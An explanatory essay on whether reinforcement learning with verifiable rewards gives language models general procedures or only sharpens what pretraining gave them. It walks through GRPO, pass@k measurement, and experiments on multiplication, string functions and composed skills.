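# Does solving problems up to a given complexity show that reinforcement learning can find general solutions?

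## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the training adjusts the model so that answers like the right ones become more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On some kinds of problem, newer models get nearly everything right up to a certain difficulty.

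A model that solves problems up to a given complexity may have learned either a *general procedure* or *heuristics*. A general procedure, such as long multiplication, gives the right answer at every size of a problem if carried out correctly. If reinforcement learning found one, perhaps it can find others, including some that no person knows yet. Heuristics are rules that give the right answer on many instances but not all, and they often fail outside the range where the model learned them. Within that range, they can produce the same score as a general procedure.

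### How the training works

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a second model, trained on human preferences, to grade each answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave RLVR its name, replaced that grader with a checking program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or tests whether the text meets a stated constraint, and returns pass or fail. A common algorithm for turning those verdicts into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round on one question goes like this:

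1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, each with a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question.
2. The program gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

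$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The update makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the steps small.

If one answer in sixteen is right, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, in general, a right answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A rare right answer therefore has a large effect on the model's update. With eight right and eight wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1.

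If all sixteen answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all sixteen are right, but that matters less because there is little left to learn. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, a group of G answers is all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^G. With one success in a thousand and groups of sixteen, that happens 98.4% of the time. One can instead keep sampling until both a right and a wrong answer have appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers this takes as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, which is three when *p* is one half, about a thousand when it is one in a thousand, about a million when it is one in a million, and infinite when it is zero.

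This is common in practice. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in another 14.5%. They also found that the signal is lost because answers are compared with the group mean, not because of reinforcement learning as such. When they gave right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 regardless of the rest of the group, all-wrong groups pushed the model away from the answers it had just tried, and test accuracy was 73.8% instead of 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. Still, a penalty on one wrong answer gives very little information about which of the many alternatives is right, and on average the push towards the right answer weakens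 as the model's chance of producing it approaches zero.

Developers have methods for dealing with this problem. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, filters out questions that the model always or never solves, which keeps training efficient but means the model doesn't train on the hardest questions. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, instead gave the model the opening of a correct solution, adjusted the opening's length so that about half of the attempts succeeded, and removed it towards the end of training. With the same training compute, the smallest model tested was 2.1 times as accurate on unseen hard problems as it was with plain GRPO.

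Two features of this process matter throughout the debate. First, training has to start from answers that the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, produces at least occasionally, or from help that somebody supplies. A solution is *navigable* here if a series of reward-driven updates can reach it from the base model in a practical amount of training. Second, the reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on R1-Zero's reasoning. A heuristic that yields the right answer gets the same reward as a general procedure, so if the heuristic works on all the training problems, the reward does not favour the procedure over it.

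### Measuring what a model can produce

A model's usual score is its success rate with one attempt per problem. Researchers measure what a model can produce at all with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The two scores can differ greatly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that an early programming model solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

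They also supplied the standard way to estimate the measure. For each problem, draw *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k* (they used 200), count the *c* correct ones, and average the following quantity over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If one of 200 answers is right, the formula gives 0.5% for pass@1 and 50% for pass@100. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^k, where *c*/*n* is the observed success rate, is biased. In this example, it gives 39% for pass@100.

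Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a made-up example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model scores higher with one attempt per problem, 53% to 13%, but lower with twenty, 67% to 84%, because extra attempts barely help it with the problem it almost never solves.

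If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large *k*, it has made existing answers more frequent without adding new ones, which is called *sharpening*. However, a model that fails all 200 attempts at a problem may still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%, so "the base model cannot solve this" always means that it did not solve it in a given number of tries.

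### Two meanings of "complexity class"

The phrase "up to a given complexity" could be confused with the computer science term "complexity class", which means a set of problems grouped by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the standard example of multiplication and factoring. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, while the fastest known method for factoring an *n*-digit number into primes takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. Only the first kind of growth counts as efficient. The definition describes growth as *n* increases without limit and does not refer to any particular *n*.

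So success up to a bound never places a model in a class in this sense, because any finite set of instances has a finite list of answers, which a program can store and look up. Aaronson points out that if there is an upper limit on how long two people talk before one judges the other to be conscious, a large enough table of replies would pass the test. The table would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Sudoku with grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. But solving every nine-by-nine puzzle in the newspaper doesn't show how a person's effort would grow on larger grids.

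People who discuss language models usually mean something looser, a *difficulty bound*, which is the largest size or number of steps among the problems considered. An experimenter who reports success "up to complexity 10" typically means ten digits, ten moves or ten steps of deduction. The strict sense is still relevant to some results, such as a proof that some tasks need a chain of thought, but most of the experiments concern difficulty bounds.

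### What six-digit multiplication can show

The table argument is weak in practice because tables grow very fast. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a pupil who has memorised every product of two-digit and three-digit numbers and so never needs to multiply. A table for three-digit numbers has 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs, which a computer, and quite possibly a language model, could store. A table for six-digit numbers has 900,000 × 900,000, or 8.1 × 10^11. Each further digit on both numbers makes the table a hundred times larger, while going from six digits to seven raises the number of single-digit products in long multiplication only from 36 to 49.

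Storing the six-digit multiplication table at five bytes per product would take about four terabytes, or two if the order of the numbers is ignored. A nine-billion-parameter model like the one Nie and colleagues trained occupies about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The model could not have seen the table's entries in training either. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or roughly 333,000 questions counting repeats. If each had been a different six-digit multiplication, they would have covered about one pair in 2.4 million. A base model's training text must also contain some worked products, but surely nowhere near hundreds of billions. A model that correctly answers nearly all of a fresh random sample is therefore not just looking up answers.

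A model can pass a test on new pairs without doing long multiplication correctly. If it answers 1,000 new pairs of six-digit numbers without an error, the usual statistical estimate is that its true error rate is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of all the pairs is still more than two billion. The errors could also follow a pattern. Suppose a model does long multiplication properly except that it mishandles any column whose total exceeds 400. With six-digit numbers, the largest column total averages around 130 and exceeds 400 in fewer than one pair in a thousand, so the model would most likely make no errors on the 1,000 pairs. With twenty-digit numbers, the largest column total averages around 450, and the same model would get most pairs wrong. The model's rule is far smaller than any table of answers, but it is still a heuristic.

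### The inference, step by step

The argument from high scores to a general ability to find procedures runs as follows.

1. The model solves nearly all fresh problems of some kind up to a difficulty bound.
2. No stored table could do this, so the model holds some compact rule.
3. That rule is the general procedure.
4. So reward-driven training can reach general procedures, both for this kind of problem and for harder ones.

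The claim that the model holds a compact rule is well supported if there are enough possible problems and the test problems did not appear in training. The claim would fail for three-digit multiplication.

The dispute begins with step 3. The model with the faulty columns fully satisfies the first two steps but fails this one, and its scores on problems within the bound could hardly have revealed the failure. Determining whether a model satisfies step 3 requires other evidence, such as tests on larger problems or an examination of what the model computes internally.

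Step 4 contains two claims, and people contest both. The first is that reinforcement learning found the procedure. Even if a model multiplies numbers of every size correctly, it may have learned the method from textbooks before reinforcement learning began, in which case reinforcement learning only made it use the method more reliably. Multiplication is an awkward example because explanations of it are so common.

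The other claim is that what worked here will work for harder problems. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei claims that how easily developers can train AI on a task is proportional to how easily they can verify it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. But even if every attempt is checked correctly, all of them may fail, in which case the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Aaronson relays a similar point from the mathematician Gil Kalai, who observed that an efficient program that could pass for human in conversation might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. Likewise, a general procedure for a hard problem could exist and fit comfortably inside a model even if training could not find it.

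Researchers hold three views on what reinforcement learning does to a base model. The first is that it sharpens the model, which means it increases the frequency of answers the model could already produce and adds no new ones. The second is that it builds procedures the base model did not have. DeepSeek was hoping for this when it predicted that unrestricted training would bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". The third is that either can happen, depending on how hard the training problems are, how they are mixed, and whether the model ever gets a first success to learn from.

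## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the model already has

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model already has, a trained model's high score would mostly be evidence about pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learned to predict huge amounts of text. It would give little reason to expect that rewards could lead a model to a procedure it hadn't learned in pretraining. Some people hold this view because of an argument about how much sampling reinforcement learning requires, and others because of experiments in which base models, given enough attempts, solve as many problems as the trained ones.

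### The cost of waiting for a first success

Ruthenis (2025) predicted in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable at some fixed tasks but that the models would fail at others. In the comments, someone asked the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo how training could teach skills that are hard to check, such as a sense of which intermediate results are worth proving. Kokotajlo answered that long problems would teach them indirectly, because a model that learns to prove theorems requiring months of effort has to learn which intermediate results are useful.

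A sceptical commenter replied that such training could not get started, because reinforcement learning on chains of thought is practical only if correct answers are already close to what the model usually writes. A model that is bad at choosing intermediate results has almost no chance of proving a very hard theorem, so it almost never earns the rewards that would teach it to choose better.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. The chance that 256 attempts include a correct one is

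$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{256} \approx 0.026\%$$

If one answer in a million is correct, about one in 62,500 GRPO groups of 16 answers will include a correct one. R1-Zero generated roughly 5.3 million answers during training, so about five would have been right if every question had been this hard. The commenter imagined attempts of a million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), which comes to a trillion tokens per correct answer.

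The chance of solving a long problem can easily be this low. Suppose a solution needs a series of independent choices, and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves a problem with ten choices about once in a thousand attempts. Doubling the number of choices squares the chance, so it solves a problem with twenty choices about once in a million attempts.

The chance of success also rises just as fast when the model improves. If training on ten-choice problems raises the success rate per choice from 50% to 90%, the model will solve twenty-choice problems 12% of the time, and seven in eight groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. This is the idea behind a *curriculum*, a series of training problems of rising difficulty. One participant in the thread guessed that developers would double both the number and the average length of their training problems every six months.

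The reply was a prediction that this would stall past some unspecified length of inference. It rested on the claim that language models represent a problem as an overlap of memorised templates. Long problems with many interlocking parts would need a different kind of internal representation, and the model would have practically no chance of stumbling on it while sampling. In the example above, the twenty-choice problems would contain a kind of choice that never came up in the ten-choice ones, so practice on the short problems wouldn't help. The disagreement is therefore about whether hard problems are mostly longer arrangements of familiar steps, and the arithmetic alone can't settle that. A comment in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* grants that language models have since contributed a result as big as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but calls it "conceptually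 stale".

Another comment under *A Bear Case* is similarly pessimistic about models learning general procedures. Its writer had expected reasoning models to learn a compact algorithm for reasoning productively for any length of time. Instead, the models seemed to have a fixed "reasoning horizon", and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. One would expect such a horizon if the models had learned heuristics, but a small chance of error at every step would also produce one.

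### What ten thousand attempts can reach

One reply in the thread disputed the premise that hard solutions are far from what models usually write. Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, does surprisingly well on MATH, a collection of competition problems, when it gets 10,000 attempts at each problem. If even that model occasionally reaches the right answer, training on progressively harder problems could extend what a model knows from pretraining a very long way. A success rate of one in 10,000 is low but workable, since about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts would include a correct answer, a hundred times as many as at a rate of one in a million.

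Another comment pointed out that a thousand worked examples are enough to bring out long, effective chains of thought in a model that did not previously produce them. A thousand examples seem too few to teach this skill from scratch, so the model probably had most of it already. The writer concluded that failing to elicit a skill from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

These replies share much of the sharpening view. In both, the ability comes from pretraining, and the main disagreement with the sceptic is about how much ability is there. Someone could consistently believe that reinforcement learning adds nothing new and also that it will take models much further than they have gone so far.

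But the Pythia example has a weakness, because with 10,000 attempts per problem, the model will get some answers right by chance. Rewarding a lucky answer makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote, which may not help with the next problem.

### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this question by comparing the pass@k of base models with that of models trained with reinforcement learning, and their results started the dispute in its current form.

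For mathematics, they mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion, each before and after GRPO training on grade-school and competition problems. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. The largest *k* was 128 on most sets and 1,024 on the smaller competition sets. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples.

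With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, *k*, grew, the base models caught up, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for strong AIME scores, including the DAPO model. These started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them.

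The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned, so "base model" there means only the model before this round of reinforcement learning.

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model solved one problem that the starting model had missed but lost four. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the model solved nearly every time and the number that it never solved.

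Yue and colleagues then trained a model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points during training, on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
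| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Throughout training, the model's success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts (pass@256) slowly fell. Switching algorithms made little difference. With each of the six algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so training also fell far short of making the model reliably solve every problem that the base model could occasionally solve.

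Their summary, that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large *k*, slightly overstates their results. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six algorithms produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. The GRPO model scored 97.2% against the base model's 96.2%, a difference of five problems. On the 821 new problems, three of the six models scored between 0.1 and 0.6 points above the base model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they fit the description "no broader than the base model" better than "narrower than the base model".

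Yue and colleagues' explanation resembles the sceptic's argument on LessWrong. Programs that learned Go through reinforcement learning could start from random play and keep improving. But there are far more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a language model has to rely on pretraining to write anything sensible. Text that departs from what pretraining favours is mostly nonsense and earns no reward, so the training keeps reinforcing the kinds of answers the model already gives.

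In *distillation*, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model at every *k* tested, so the test can detect when training expands what a model can solve. R1 owes some of its reasoning to reinforcement learning, but it started from a much larger base model, and the comparison can't show whether the patterns the smaller model learned from R1 came from R1's pretraining or its reinforcement learning.

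The main measurement has held up. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, found that many base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and the 2024 AIME problems when they get 1,024 attempts at each. They took this as a sign that current methods largely sharpen what the model already has. But the result also limits what these tests can settle. If the base model already solves 96% of a test at large *k*, the trained model can show something new only on the remaining 4%. *MATH-Beyond* therefore introduces a benchmark meant for methods that go beyond the base model.

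### Lucky guesses and real solutions

A program that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses as well as real solutions, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems, or 19 out of 30. Language models don't guess evenly, so the true effect could be larger or smaller, but some of the 23 problems out of 30 that the base model solved may have been lucky guesses.

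Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They had the base model answer the AIME problems many times without any reasoning, and removed those that it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, since these looked guessable. On the 18 problems that were left, the comparison came out much as before. They also read the chains of thought behind correct answers on the hardest problems, meaning those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts:

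- On grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, and had a sound chain for 23.
- On the filtered AIME problems, the base model solved seven. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had a sound chain. The trained model solved six, four of them with a sound chain.
- On problems with images, both models had a sound chain for seven out of eight.

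Most of the base model's rare successes therefore seem to be more than guesses, although the AIME numbers are tiny. Judging a chain of thought is also hard. Yue and colleagues hand-picked two of the base model's answers from 2,048 attempts as examples of correct reasoning on the hardest AIME problems. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After several failed tries, the model set up a valid equation. It then added the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancelled when the model subtracted the second sum from the first, so its final answer of 73 was right. The base model clearly had the method, but whether this counts as a correct solution depends on how strict the standard is.

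Guessing is much less of a problem in the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. These results are the study's best evidence that the base model's advantage at large *k* is real.

Yue and colleagues also tried to show that the trained model's way of reasoning was already present in the base model, using *perplexity*. This measures how surprising a text is to a model, as an average over its tokens:

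$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}}$$

Here *T* is the length of the answer in tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gives to one token, given the problem and the earlier part of the answer. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were, by this measure, about as unsurprising to the base model as the answers that the base model was most likely to write itself.

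This evidence is weaker than it seems. It covers only two problems, and an average over a long text can hide a single unlikely step. If one token in a thousand-token answer, such as the one that introduces the decisive idea, has a probability of one in a million under the base model, it raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4%. That increase would not stand out in a comparison like this one, but the unlikely token would make the answer about as hard to find as solutions to the problems in the sampling argument. Low perplexity shows that the trained model's text is, on average, likely under the base model, but not whether the base model would have produced the key idea.

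### Small models with a known history

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, which makes it hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* by training small models from scratch, after deriving a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

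Their derivation starts from the goal that GRPO and similar methods pursue, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Let *Q* be the base model's chance of answering a given problem correctly and β the weight of the penalty. For the model that best meets this goal, the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{aQ}{(1 - Q) + aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

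Ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a*. With β = 0.1, *a* is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of one in a thousand to 96%, but a rate of one in a million to only 2.2%. If the base model never solves a problem, the rate stays at zero. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO reweights what the base model already does and can't discover completely new solutions.

The formula supports a narrower conclusion. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the case where the probability is exactly zero hardly matters in practice. In other cases, how restrictive the formula is depends on β. Once β falls below about 0.07, the ideal model solves the one-in-a-million problem more than half the time. Yue and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs and a β of 0.001 in one, and at that setting the formula allows near-certain success on the same problem.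 With such weak penalties, the obstacle is that training never samples the rare success it would need to reinforce, as in the sampling argument. The formula also treats each problem separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all problems. Practice on easy problems can therefore change its chances on hard ones, and a curriculum depends on this effect.

The experiments are more informative. Ni and colleagues built models with about 45 million parameters and trained them to apply two operations to strings of characters. One operation replaces every character with another according to a fixed mapping, and the other moves the first character to the end. They pretrained each model on 67 million examples, fine-tuned it on 2,000 and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000. They then tested the models on four kinds of problems beyond the familiar ones.

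Models pretrained only on one-step and two-step problems scored zero on three-step problems both before and after GRPO. When three-step problems made up 2.5% to 33.3% of the pretraining data, GRPO raised accuracy on them by 8 to 39 percentage points.

Models trained on strings of five and six characters failed on strings of seven, with or without GRPO. When pretraining included some seven-character strings, GRPO raised scores by up to 21 points.

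A model that had learned the mapping on one set of characters scored zero on the same mapping written in another set, even after reinforcement learning with GRPO. A version with half a billion parameters also scored zero.

Models that could apply either of two operations twice in a row could not apply one and then the other, and training them with GRPO did not help. Including just 2.5% of combined problems in pretraining raised accuracy on such problems to 75% before any reinforcement learning.

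A person who understood "replace each character according to the mapping, then repeat" would have no trouble with a third round. These models could handle one and two rounds, but they had evidently not learned the general procedure, and reinforcement learning did not turn what they had learned into one. If larger models behave the same way, a model could score highly up to a bound after any amount of such training and still lack a general procedure.

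The one exception was models that had seen only two-step and three-step problems. They also scored zero on one-step problems, but GRPO on those problems then raised their accuracy by six points. Every longer solution contains a single step, so the models presumably had some small chance of producing one alone. GRPO made no difference where the chance of success was effectively zero, as with the three-step problems. The experiments therefore confirm that training needs a first success. They provide less evidence about what happens after that, because the GRPO stage was very short and did not move gradually from easy problems to hard ones.

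The same study found uneven gains in ordinary models. GRPO improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 31.2 points on MATH500 but by only 5.2 on a set of questions about drugs. It improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.4 points on MATH500 and 16.7 on the drug questions. Ni and colleagues attribute this to how well each task fits what the model learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but they can't check it directly because they don't know what was in either model's pretraining data.

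### Gains from meaningless rewards

If reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the model already has, the reward might not even need to be accurate, because almost any push in the right direction could bring those abilities out. Ni and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and others, for the finding that GRPO can produce substantial gains in mathematics even with rewards that don't properly track whether an answer is right.

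A rise in test scores doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned new mathematics. A model can't learn which methods work from a reward that carries no information about correctness. If scores rise under such a reward, the model must already have had the methods, and the training must have changed how often it used them.

But the finding only covers gains that spurious rewards can produce, and accurate rewards might produce further gains of a different kind. It is mainly useful as a control, since researchers can check how much of the improvement appears without accurate rewards before concluding that those rewards taught the model something.

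### Lost variety and short training

The trained model may have learned something even if the base model solves more problems at large *k*. Training makes a model's answers more alike, and varied answers raise pass@k. For example, a base model that solves each problem in a test on 2% of attempts would score about 99% with 256 attempts per problem. A trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest would still score 70%. The trained model might have gained real skill on most of the problems while settling on a bad approach to the others.

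Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's output more random until it was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so they concluded that lost variety is only part of the explanation. However, they increased the randomness of every token choice equally, which makes the wording less predictable but may not bring back an approach that the model no longer produces. The test therefore weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

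The scale of the training also matters. The 450-step run in the table used a far smaller model than R1-Zero and produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many. It also used each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the success rate with one attempt rose by 16 points on those problems but by only three on new ones. This suggests that the model was increasingly adapting to its training problems, which could have narrowed the range of other problems it could solve. A run of the same length with more new problems might have produced a different result.

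Two of their other results suggest that the training recipe may matter. Having the model write 32 answers per question instead of eight slightly improved its performance at large *k*, while adding the penalty for drifting from the base model made that performance much worse. The trained model did not overtake the base model in either case. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training would eventually change that, and some later runs have passed their base models' limits.

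## The view that reinforcement learning finds new procedures

People who believe that reinforcement learning builds new procedures mostly accept that it can only reward what a model already sometimes writes. But they point out that the model doesn't have to write a whole solution before training starts. If it sometimes gets each part right, training can make the parts more reliable and reward the model for joining them, until it solves problems that it would practically never have solved before. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from a theory that people acquire new skills by combining the ones they have and practising the combination.

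### How small gains multiply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, base the simplest version of the argument on the same multiplication as the earlier example of ten-choice and twenty-choice problems. If a problem takes *M* independent steps, the chance of solving it is roughly the product of the chances at each step:

$$P \approx p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_M$$

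If a problem has five steps and the chance of getting each one right is 30%, the model solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the chance per step to 70%, a little more than double, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time, almost seventy times as often.

Wang and colleagues call a problem "null" for a model if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible with failing all of 128 attempts. They call it "feasible" if the rate is at least 12.5%. In the example, the problem goes from null to feasible even if training never includes a five-step problem.

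They tested this with four invented systems of algebra. One disguises the addition of whole numbers as moves forwards and backwards, written in a letter code. Another adds the positions of three rotors, as on a simplified Enigma cipher machine. The third combines knitting instructions and the fourth combines turns of a Rubik's cube, and in both the order matters. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with GRPO for 100 steps, using only problems with a single operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations.

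After training, 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts became feasible, and the trained models solved those about 60% of the time on average. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of operations grew. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

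The base models may still have had some chance of success. A model with the 0.24% success rate from the example would fail 128 attempts in a row 73% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts, would usually have counted such a problem as solvable by the base model. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how to present an answer. Even on single operations, the reward started near zero, and the checking program accepted only an exact match in a fixed format.

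The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously done well, though this mostly did not happen with the Qwen models. GRPO maximises the average reward, so it can improve one skill while weakening another.

Multiplying the per-step accuracies also shows how small errors can produce a "reasoning horizon" like the one in the LessWrong thread. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 82% of twenty-step problems but fails on very long ones, even if it follows a general procedure.

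### Learning to combine functions

The product formula assumes that the model attempts every step in the right order. Yuan and colleagues found that this can be the hardest part to learn.

Researchers wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, such as one that removes repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does by *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates its own correct answers. The model saw the functions' definitions while producing those answers, but not afterwards. In the second stage, it got only function names and an input, and had to work out the result. The researchers trained it on nested calls using one set of functions and tested it on nested calls using the others, so every tested combination was new.

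| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training with GRPO on pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. Another run mixed single functions with pairs. On problems with five functions, the trained model then beat the model it started from by 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that such leads shrink and then reverse as attempts increase. Yuan and colleagues also saw the lead shrink on problems with one or two functions. They conclude that earlier tests missed new skills because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

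The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. Under the product formula, it should have solved 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than a quarter. The wrong answers to three-function problems explain why. Models without GRPO on pairs mostly ignored the nesting and worked out a single function, or misread which function applied to what. After GRPO on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and its main remaining problem was mistakes inside individual functions.

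This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that practice on single operations is enough. A plausible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' models could already work through a chain of additions, while Yuan and colleagues' first stage trained Llama only on single functions. Llama's pretraining data must have included nested function calls, so GRPO may have partly restored a skill that the first stage had weakened. But rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs did not restore it, which suggests that GRPO did something more.

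The model did worse on deeper nesting than its score on pairs would predict. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would predict 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The model scored about half the predicted figure on three functions and a little over a third of it on four. Either its grasp of nesting weakened with depth or the individual steps got harder. Harder steps are probably part of the reason, because some functions lengthen the string. One puts a mark on each side of every character, which triples the length of the next function's input.

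Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, provides better evidence of generality. A model that had learned the string functions and the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Training with GRPO on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, though neither run contained any Countdown puzzles. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

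Before training, the model in this study already solved about 5% of three-function problems and, given several attempts, most of the two-function problems it would train on. Training therefore had successes to reward from the start and needed no hints. The study adds evidence about what happens after a first success. Its model got beyond the depth it had seen in pretraining, which Ni and colleagues' smaller models never did.

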